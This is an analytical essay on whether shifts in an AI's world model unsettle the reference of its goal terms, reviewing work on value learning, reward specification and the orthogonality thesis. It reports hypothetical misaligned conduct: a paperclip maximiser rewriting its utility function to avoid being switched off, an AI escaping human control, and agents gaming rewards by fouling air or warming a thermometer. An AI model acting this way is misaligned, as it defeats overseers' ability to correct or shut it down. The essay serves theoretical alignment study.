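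The essay rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's view that models join the chains of communication that Kripke described. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone could count the occurrences of "and" in Kant without caring what Kant meant. Part of the evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support because the model was largely repeating published descriptions. The comparison with counting is also incomplete, since the essay itself holds that a model absorbs a conception of the world from its training, and counting "and" doesn't give anyone such a conception.

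If designers' intentions fix the referent, a model that revises its theory by itself keeps its old goal, because the revision does not change what its designers wanted it to do. Retraining may change the goal, since the people who retrain the model may have new intentions. But a general intention to produce true sentences does not determine what each word refers to. If Newton's contemporaries had built a machine to say true things about mass, their intention would not have favoured rest mass over relativistic mass.

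### Pointing with examples

Some proposals start from the goal rather than the system's words. In 2018 the AI researcher Charlie Steiner examined the idea of teaching an AI human values by pointing to examples of them. The AI would first learn a model of the world from unlabelled data. People would then show it a few examples of good behaviour, and it would look for what they had in common and try to produce more of it.

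Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why learning a concept from people's examples fails. The concept that best fits the examples is "the things people would give as examples". In ordinary cases this matches what people meant, but a capable AI could make things that fit the concept only because they fool people. If people point to strawberries, a convincing plastic strawberry might satisfy the learned concept.

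One remedy is to treat the examples as someone's attempt to communicate. If people show the AI real strawberries and never plastic ones, the AI can infer that plastic ones are wrong. But it must then identify the communicator as the people themselves, not the whole process that generates the examples, which might include their mistakes. Steiner realised that specifying the people is also an act of reference, so the AI would need to solve the problem of reference once before it could use the remedy.

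Steiner had also hoped to give the AI a preference for concepts people find obvious. With gestures and broken Latin, we could teach an ancient Roman to pick out horses, but potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, would take a long course in physics. An AI might learn our concepts from a few examples if horses were also a simple concept for it and potassium-40 a complicated one. In 1775, the preference could also have misled an AI, because phlogiston was then an obvious concept to a chemist, while "enough oxygen and no carbon monoxide" would have needed a long explanation.

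### A particular thing, or whatever fits the description

Philosophers call a desire *de re* if it is about a particular thing and *de dicto* if it is about whatever fits a description. Two people may both want to buy the oldest house in the street and believe that it is number 12. One has fallen in love with number 12 and would still want it if number 30 turned out to be older. The other collects old houses and would then want number 30 instead. The first buyer's desire is *de re* and the second's is *de dicto*.

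If a designer in 1775 had told an agent to fill a sickroom with the air that has the least phlogiston, the designer could have wanted either the gas in Priestley's jar or whatever fits the description. Kitcher's two soliloquies present the same choice, and the agent could not tell from the instruction alone which one applies.

The distinction also affects whom an AI's descriptions of people are about. Cappelen and Dever consider reading SmartCredit's verdict on Lucie as "something with all these properties is high risk". On that reading, if some of the data about her are wrong, she lacks some of the properties and the verdict is not strictly about her. Alternatively, they treat the data as a file about the person it came from, much as a doctor's notes can contain errors and still be about the patient.

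*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) gives a moral example. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat asks whether animals have souls. We could explain at length why souls are not what matters, or answer the question we think the altruist was really asking. One reply is that a language model is good at identifying the intended question, because it learned its picture of the world in order to work out what people mean. It would know what people believed about souls even if the concept is invalid. That knowledge would help, but the altruist might have cared about the capacity to suffer, the capacity to reason, or life after death, and the answer for a cow depends on which.

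### Descriptions that begin with sense data

June Ku has defended a description theory for AI goals in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* and in the discussions that followed. Under this proposal, an AI with unlimited computing power would work out people's values from their brains. It would first find the decision procedure that best matches each brain's causal workings and behaviour, interpreting the person charitably. It would then assign meanings on the basis that sense data refer to their own occurrence and everything else refers through logical and causal combinations of sense data, such as "the cause of these sensations".

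Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist. Each term has an intension, a rule that gives its referent in every possible world. Unlike the older description theory, the approach can handle Twin Earth, because "the liquid that causes *these* sensations" refers to H₂O for a speaker on Earth and XYZ for a speaker on Twin Earth. It also has an advantage when theories change. The description belongs to the person's brain and not to the AI's theory of physics, so the AI could apply it again after adopting a new theory.

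To apply the proposal again, the AI would need to find the brain and its sensations in the new theory. The proposal assumes a complete causal model of the world, and Ku says the first version takes the world's ontology as given, perhaps from the model the AI has inferred. It therefore explains how to interpret values in terms of an ontology the AI already has, but not how to get from one ontology to the next. A later summary, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, adds a step that replaces the terms in each person's values with their referents before comparing people. For a term such as "phlogiston", there might be no referent to substitute.

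Ku prefers to revise a concept rather than abandon it where possible. If consciousness turns out to be a physical process, Ku thinks we should say that it differs from what we expected rather than deny that it exists, because denying it would make it hard to explain why suffering is bad. This resembles Putnam's benefit of the doubt and raises the same question of how much revision is reasonable. Ku hopes that if other people replace every part of the theory, it will be "more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than phlogiston".

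### Reward as notation

A designer might try to avoid these questions by specifying what an agent should do instead of what its words stand for. Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward this way in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, for each experience and tries to maximise the total it expects. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In decision theory, we can double every utility and add ten without changing any choice. Abel and Ho therefore regard rewards as notation whose meaning is a preference over policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation.

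Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some ways of dividing policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the present situation. Suppose an agent tends stoves in two rooms in turn, and can burn coal or wood in each. Its designer will accept either fuel as long as it is the same in both rooms. Coal must earn more reward than wood in the second room for coal–coal to beat coal–wood, but less for wood–wood to beat wood–coal, so no such reward function can express the designer's preference.

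Changing the notation can also change the meaning by accident. If a designer rewards an agent whenever it improves the air in a sickroom, but does not penalise it for making the air worse, the agent may earn the most reward by repeatedly fouling the air with candles and restoring it with plants. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out what form extra rewards must take to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

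This approach makes the phlogiston goal look much less troubling, because it doesn't require deciding whether "phlogiston" refers to anything. "Remove phlogiston" and "add oxygen" have the same meaning if both rank bringing in plants above doing nothing, and doing nothing above lighting candles.

But a policy is a rule about what to do in situations, and someone has to define those situations. If they are states of the agent's old model, such as "the air is rich in phlogiston", an agent with a new model has to translate them and faces de Blanc's problem again. If they are histories of observations, as in later work by Michael Bowling and colleagues that Abel and Ho describe, a change of theory does not change the policies. The preference then concerns what the agent observes, so warming the thermometer with a candle could again satisfy it. The designer can rank lighting the stove above using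 the candle, but only by knowing which of the agent's movements light a stove, which is a fact about the world and not only about the agent's observations.

Whether two goals have the same meaning also depends on what the agent can do. Abel and Ho point out that a driver's map can leave out bicycle paths without changing the choice of route, since cars cannot use them. The simpler map works just as well until the driver gets a bicycle. Likewise, the goals of increasing rest mass and increasing relativistic mass have the same meaning for an agent that can only bolt iron to a resting body, but different meanings once it acquires an accelerator. A designer in 1700 could have prevented this by ranking in advance the policies that use an accelerator, but would have had to decide whether a body gains mass when it moves faster.

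## Whether unstable reference limits arbitrary goals, 2016–2026

A designer in 1700 could have given an agent a workable goal about mass without noticing that the goal did not cover accelerators. Since 2016, several writers have treated gaps like this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The part of their case that concerns reference runs as follows:

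1. An agent that becomes much more intelligent will replace some of its theories, and its ontology will change with them.
2. A change of theory can leave the referent of a goal term unsettled.
3. The old goal does not settle what the term should refer to now.
4. So a very intelligent agent will not simply keep an arbitrary goal it began with.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because the premises are only that a change of theory *can* unsettle a goal term. An agent told in 1897 to keep electrons in a trap could have learned Bohr's theory, then quantum mechanics, then quantum field theory, and left the trap switched on throughout. The premises imply only that a very intelligent agent could not simply keep *some* of the goals it might have begun with. How much this limits the thesis depends on how many goals are like the ones about mass and caloric rather than the one about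 electrons.

### What the premises assume about reference

The claim that intelligence brings theory change does not depend on any view about reference, but it does not hold for every agent. An agent that can form hypotheses only about classical atoms never gives up its ontology, however much it learns.

Whether a change of theory unsettles a goal term depends heavily on the account of reference. If Kuhn's and Feyerabend's 1962 argument is right, a change of theory could unsettle nearly every theoretical term. On the causal-historical theory, it does not unsettle "gold" or "electron". Under Lewis's strict definition, "phlogiston" refers to nothing, so the phlogiston goal is useless to the agent but not unsettled. Field's account supports the premise best, because on his view Newton's use of "mass" does not pick out one quantity.

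Field's account also supports the claim that the old goal does not determine how to interpret it under a new model. Kitcher would look beyond the goal's wording to what the designer meant, which might resolve the question. If a goal term stands for a natural latent, an agent whose new model meets the theorem's conditions can calculate the old quantity from that model, so the question does not arise.

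A broader version of this claim does not depend on any one account of reference. The crude causal reading makes "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, and Lewis's strict reading makes it refer to nothing. Each answer is definite, but an agent told to "remove phlogiston from the air" has to use one of them, and the instruction does not specify which. A philosopher could reply that one theory of reference is correct, so the term has a definite referent and the agent is right or wrong about it. The goal would then be well defined in principle, but to know whether to remove the oxygen, the agent would in practice have to resolve a question that philosophers have disputed since the 1960s.

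### Minds that can survive a change of theory

Gillis (2016) begins *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* by saying that some utility functions do not "coherently map onto the physics of our universe". According to Gillis, a mind with such a function would not process information meaningfully, and there is little use in calling it a mind.

This argument is too hasty. The goal "remove phlogiston from the air" does not map onto physics either, but an agent with that goal could have run experiments for years and learned a great deal of chemistry from them.

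Gillis also argues that most people get through ontological crises surprisingly well because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person's priorities differ somewhat between morning and evening, and people also carry around imagined versions of other people's views. When a discovery upsets their picture of the world, each of these partial selves responds differently. Some responses fail, and the person gradually merges the ones that work, though their values may shift in the process.

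If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, then any mind that can do original science must be open to changes in its values. An AI would need to do such science to escape human control, so an AI that could escape could not be a rigid paperclip maximiser. An AI rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips would model people incorrectly, and people could notice its errors and destroy it in time. Gillis does not find this very comforting, because the dangerous AI might first drift to another goal that is just as alien.

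The argument depends on that condition, and the only evidence for it comes from humans. An agent could revise its beliefs freely while keeping a separate record of the theory its designers had in mind, as Lewis's historian of physics does. It would still need a way to apply the old goal to the new theory, but it wouldn't need several competing selves. One of Gillis's examples of pioneering science is solving protein folding. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program trained towards a fixed objective, largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins. Gillis could fairly answer that AlphaFold was not an agent and never had to give up an ontology.

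### Goals that the agent has to interpret

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues against what he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent never changes its final goal because it would then be less likely to achieve that goal. He objects to separating an agent's goal from its understanding of the world, because the agent needs that understanding to know what the goal means.

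He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose an AI has used up all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, in making more paperclips. If the AI decides that an object nobody can ever use as a paperclip is not a paperclip, it will stop well before it has converted the universe. Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* similarly asks whether a paperclip maximiser might interpret the word "paperclip" more loosely once it learns that static electricity can attract paper.

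Both examples could arise without a scientific revolution. They show that the meaning of "paperclip" leaves open whether shape or use matters more, which a designer could have noticed beforehand. Petersen suggested that a designer might avoid the question by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects, with tolerances. Totschnig thinks that even this would fail. A size given in metres, for instance, depends on the definition of the metre, which since 1983 has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. That definition depends in turn on the definitions of "light", "vacuum" and "second", and all of these rest on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong.

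This is close to the argument for incommensurability, and it has the same weakness. Physicists have defined the metre by a metal bar, by the wavelength of light from krypton and by the speed of light. They chose each new definition to keep the length the same, as far as anyone could measure, so an agent cutting wire to length would not have had to change anything. Totschnig is right that no specification covers every case. A 50-millimetre paperclip flying past at 60 per cent of the speed of light measures only 40 millimetres, and Newton's contemporaries would not have said whether it met the specification. But an agent with an ordinary factory never has to decide cases like this.

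Totschnig's argument works better for goals that mention the ether, phlogiston or vital force. If someone asked us to pursue such a goal today, we could read it as the people who wrote it did and conclude that nobody can achieve it. Or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known what we know. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over how judges should interpret an old constitution. He concludes that an AI that reinterprets its goal in effect chooses its own goal, even if the wording stays the same.

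The finality argument has a gap here. Suppose the agent with a Newtonian goal about mass considers rewriting the goal to mention only rest mass. It should refuse if the change would lead to less mass. But the new goal would rank the 0.1 kg plate above the accelerator, and the old goal does not rank the two, so the old goal gives the agent no clear reason to refuse.

However, the gap is narrow, because an unsettled goal term only lets the agent choose among the readings the term allows. It gives the agent no reason to adopt an unrelated goal. If the agent considered changing its goal to making paperclips or promoting human happiness, it would expect to increase the body's mass less often on either reading of "mass", so the finality argument would still apply.

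For larger changes, Totschnig relies on a different argument, which does not involve reference and which he calls incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it, and so would adopt only goals it considered valid. Arbital answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that a paperclip maximiser chooses its next program by how many paperclips the program would produce, not by whether the program is justified. The agent could understand everything people say about justification and still not use it to make decisions. Totschnig would need to show that understanding a value makes an agent act on it, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis deny.

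### Maps that do not quite fit

Classical decision theory keeps what an agent knows separate from what it values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes this separation as an assumption made in advance, and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" for relying on it. Even within decision theory, the separation is limited, because the agent's ontology determines which outcomes its utility function can score. If the agent learns that its list of outcomes was wrong, the utilities it assigned to them no longer apply.

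*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) gives the clearest version of the argument from reference. It argues that more intelligent agents have more realistic ontologies, and that a utility function is most naturally expressed in some ontology, so intelligence and goals are correlated. Taylor takes this to contradict Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that having a goal need not involve any difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

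The correlation would be harmless if each new ontology only added detail to the old one, so that a structure-preserving map (a homomorphism) linked the two. Taylor argues that changes in physics have not been like this. He compares them to discovering that a house has more rooms than its floor plan shows, and that the rooms connect differently. We can still match the plan to the house, but only by distorting the plan.

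Newton's term "mass", for example, has no exact match in relativity. If two 1 kg lumps, each moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together, the result has a rest mass of 2.5 kg instead of 2 kg. Matching Newton's mass with rest mass therefore distorts his rule that masses add, while matching it with relativistic mass distorts a different rule. An agent could measure the distortion and choose the match with the least, as de Blanc proposed. Taylor replies that the choice of measure itself looks like a preference, which rationality does not dictate.

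That reply supports the claim that the old goal does not settle the matter, but it also helps defend the orthogonality thesis. If rationality does not dictate the measure, equally intelligent agents could use different measures and so pursue different goals. Taylor accepts part of this and rejects the view that goals converge on one point as intelligence increases. The "oblique" in the title means that goals shift with intelligence but are not fixed by it. Taylor roughly guesses that goals and intelligence are only about three degrees from perfect alignment, but admits that it is unclear what the number measures. One reader guessed 60 degrees, and the argument about ontologies does not favour either figure.

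The LessWrong post *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* prompted a similar point about less intelligent agents, that some goals do not fit into overly simple world models. For example, an animal that cannot do mathematics cannot want to prove theorems. Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" allows for such cases. The goal of removing phlogiston is an exception of the opposite kind, since a chemist in 1775 could pursue it more straightforwardly than a chemist today.

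### The separate argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026 under the name lumpenspace, accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality and that very strange minds are possible. But it denies that we should expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving to hold on to a "semantically thin" goal from its training, such as making paperclips.

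According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser that hoped to dominate the future would have to do all of the following:

- learn enough science and strategy to win,
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes of ontology,
- go on wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training,
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and
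- hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly.

Only the task of keeping the concept coherent concerns reference, and the author grants that a paperclip maximiser could manage it. But the author objects that translating between fundamental physics and bent wire takes resources, so the AI might lose to rivals that do not have to do it. The author, who is influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, expects the winners to value intelligence itself.

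The essay does not estimate how much translation would slow an AI's growth. Growing from a single atom to the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would take about 266 doublings. If translation made an AI grow 1 per cent more slowly than a rival, the AI would have doubled about 263 times when the rival had doubled 266 times, and would be about a sixth of the rival's size. That could be fatal in a war, but a small disadvantage would have less time to accumulate than in biological evolution, where the time may be endless. The AI could also postpone the translation until it had finished expanding, because energy and knowledge are useful for almost any goal. According to the essay, an AI can seek knowledge as a means, but such an AI would probably not fare as well under selection.

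Competition can also change an agent's goal when nobody doubts what the goal's terms mean. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers might switch it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them while it cared only about paperclips, so it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes equal weight and makes the code easy for them to check. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later, among equally powerful rivals, it gives up nearly all of its original goal in order to survive, although "paperclip" still means the same thing. Miller and colleagues accept, however, that an AI far more powerful than everything around it could keep any goal.

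A change of theory could also affect the goal the essay expects AIs to end up with, which is valuing intelligence for its own sake. "Intelligence" could turn out to cover several abilities that do not always increase together, just as "mass" covered two quantities. An AI with this goal would then have to decide which abilities to increase.

### What ontology shifts have to do with orthogonality

One critic commented under the essay that ontology shifts and ontological crises were already well discussed on LessWrong, and asked, "What does this have to do with orthogonality?" The critic said the thesis is about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. In the critic's view, it is not the claim that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or competition, which the critic called trivially false. The author replied that the strong form of the thesis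 is indeed that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and objected to limiting it to a universe without competitors. Another reader complained that the author sometimes denied that an AI *should be expected* to keep a thin goal and sometimes denied that it *can*.

The critic is right about competition, since it would still be possible to build a paperclip maximiser even if such systems always lost to their rivals. Even this modest form of the thesis matters in practice, because it implies that an AI will not become kind just by becoming intelligent.

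In answer to the critic, Bostrom's graph could have an agent at every point even if agents could not keep their goals as their intelligence changed. A very intelligent agent could want to maintain the energy, the entropy or the temperature of the air in a room, and a less intelligent one could want to keep caloric there. It is unclear which of the more intelligent agents, if any, has the same goal as the less intelligent one. The orthogonality thesis can be true without an answer to this question, but predicting that a particular AI will keep its goal as it learns requires one.

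The problem also affects one of Arbital's arguments for the strong form. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so Arbital concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. But suppose the aliens offered to pay us for removing phlogiston from the air. We could ask them what they meant, or bring in some plants and see whether we were paid. An agent that wanted phlogiston removed for its own sake would have nobody to ask and no payment to check, so it would face a difficulty that we would not.

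Arbital accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents found it especially hard to work out how to keep pursuing any goal except kindness to all sapient life. But the difficulty with phlogiston applies to kindness too, because a new theory of the mind could just as easily unsettle what "sapient" refers to. This difficulty complicates the strong form of the thesis, but it doesn't make kind agents any easier to build than unkind ones.

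### Building in an answer

A designer can give an agent a rule for what to do when a goal term becomes unsettled. The rule might be to choose rest mass, stop, toss a coin, or use de Blanc's map. If the rule is part of the goal, the old goal settles what the agent should do.

The rule could have the same problem if it used words such as "designer" or "harm" that also needed translating. De Blanc's map avoids this because it compares only the structure of the two models. The translation may be bad, but it always gives the agent a definite goal, which is enough to show that such an agent is possible.

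Goals about the agent's own sensor readings also avoid this form of the problem, at least for an idealised agent whose sensors never change. If a real agent replaced its thermometer, it would have to decide whether "my thermometer" meant the old device or the new one.

If only goals about sensor readings survived, the range of possible goals would be much narrower than the orthogonality thesis suggests. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a similar possibility was worth taking seriously, though not the most likely outcome. On this view, only goals that are direct functions of sense data may stay stable in powerful AI systems, because only they can be adequately supervised when a system retrains itself. Arbital points out that this would be bad news, since it could rule out goals that concern people's welfare.

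### Lost goals, incomplete goals and convergence

The argument gives limited support to the conclusion that some goals cannot be kept. Even a strict reading of "remove phlogiston from the air" can guide an agent until it is certain that there is no phlogiston. An agent can also keep the wording of any goal and every ranking on which the possible readings agree. The agent with the Newtonian goal about mass loses nothing when it learns relativity, because its goal never ranked the accelerator against the 0.1 kg plate.

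The argument does show that many goals are incompletely specified. The wording of a goal, together with all the facts of a new theory, may not determine what the agent should do, even if the agent is perfectly rational and wants to be faithful to its original goal. A full description of such an agent's goal would also have to include its rule for resolving unsettled terms. The orthogonality thesis can accommodate this by counting that rule as part of the goal.

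The argument from unstable reference does not show that goals converge on human values or anything else. Its defenders mostly accept this about human values. Gillis expects an AI's goals to become alien, and lumpenspace does not promise that an AI that values intelligence will be kind. The case for convergence rests on competition instead. Unstable reference is more likely to make goals diverge, because agents that start with the same instruction and learn the same physics can still interpret the instruction differently.
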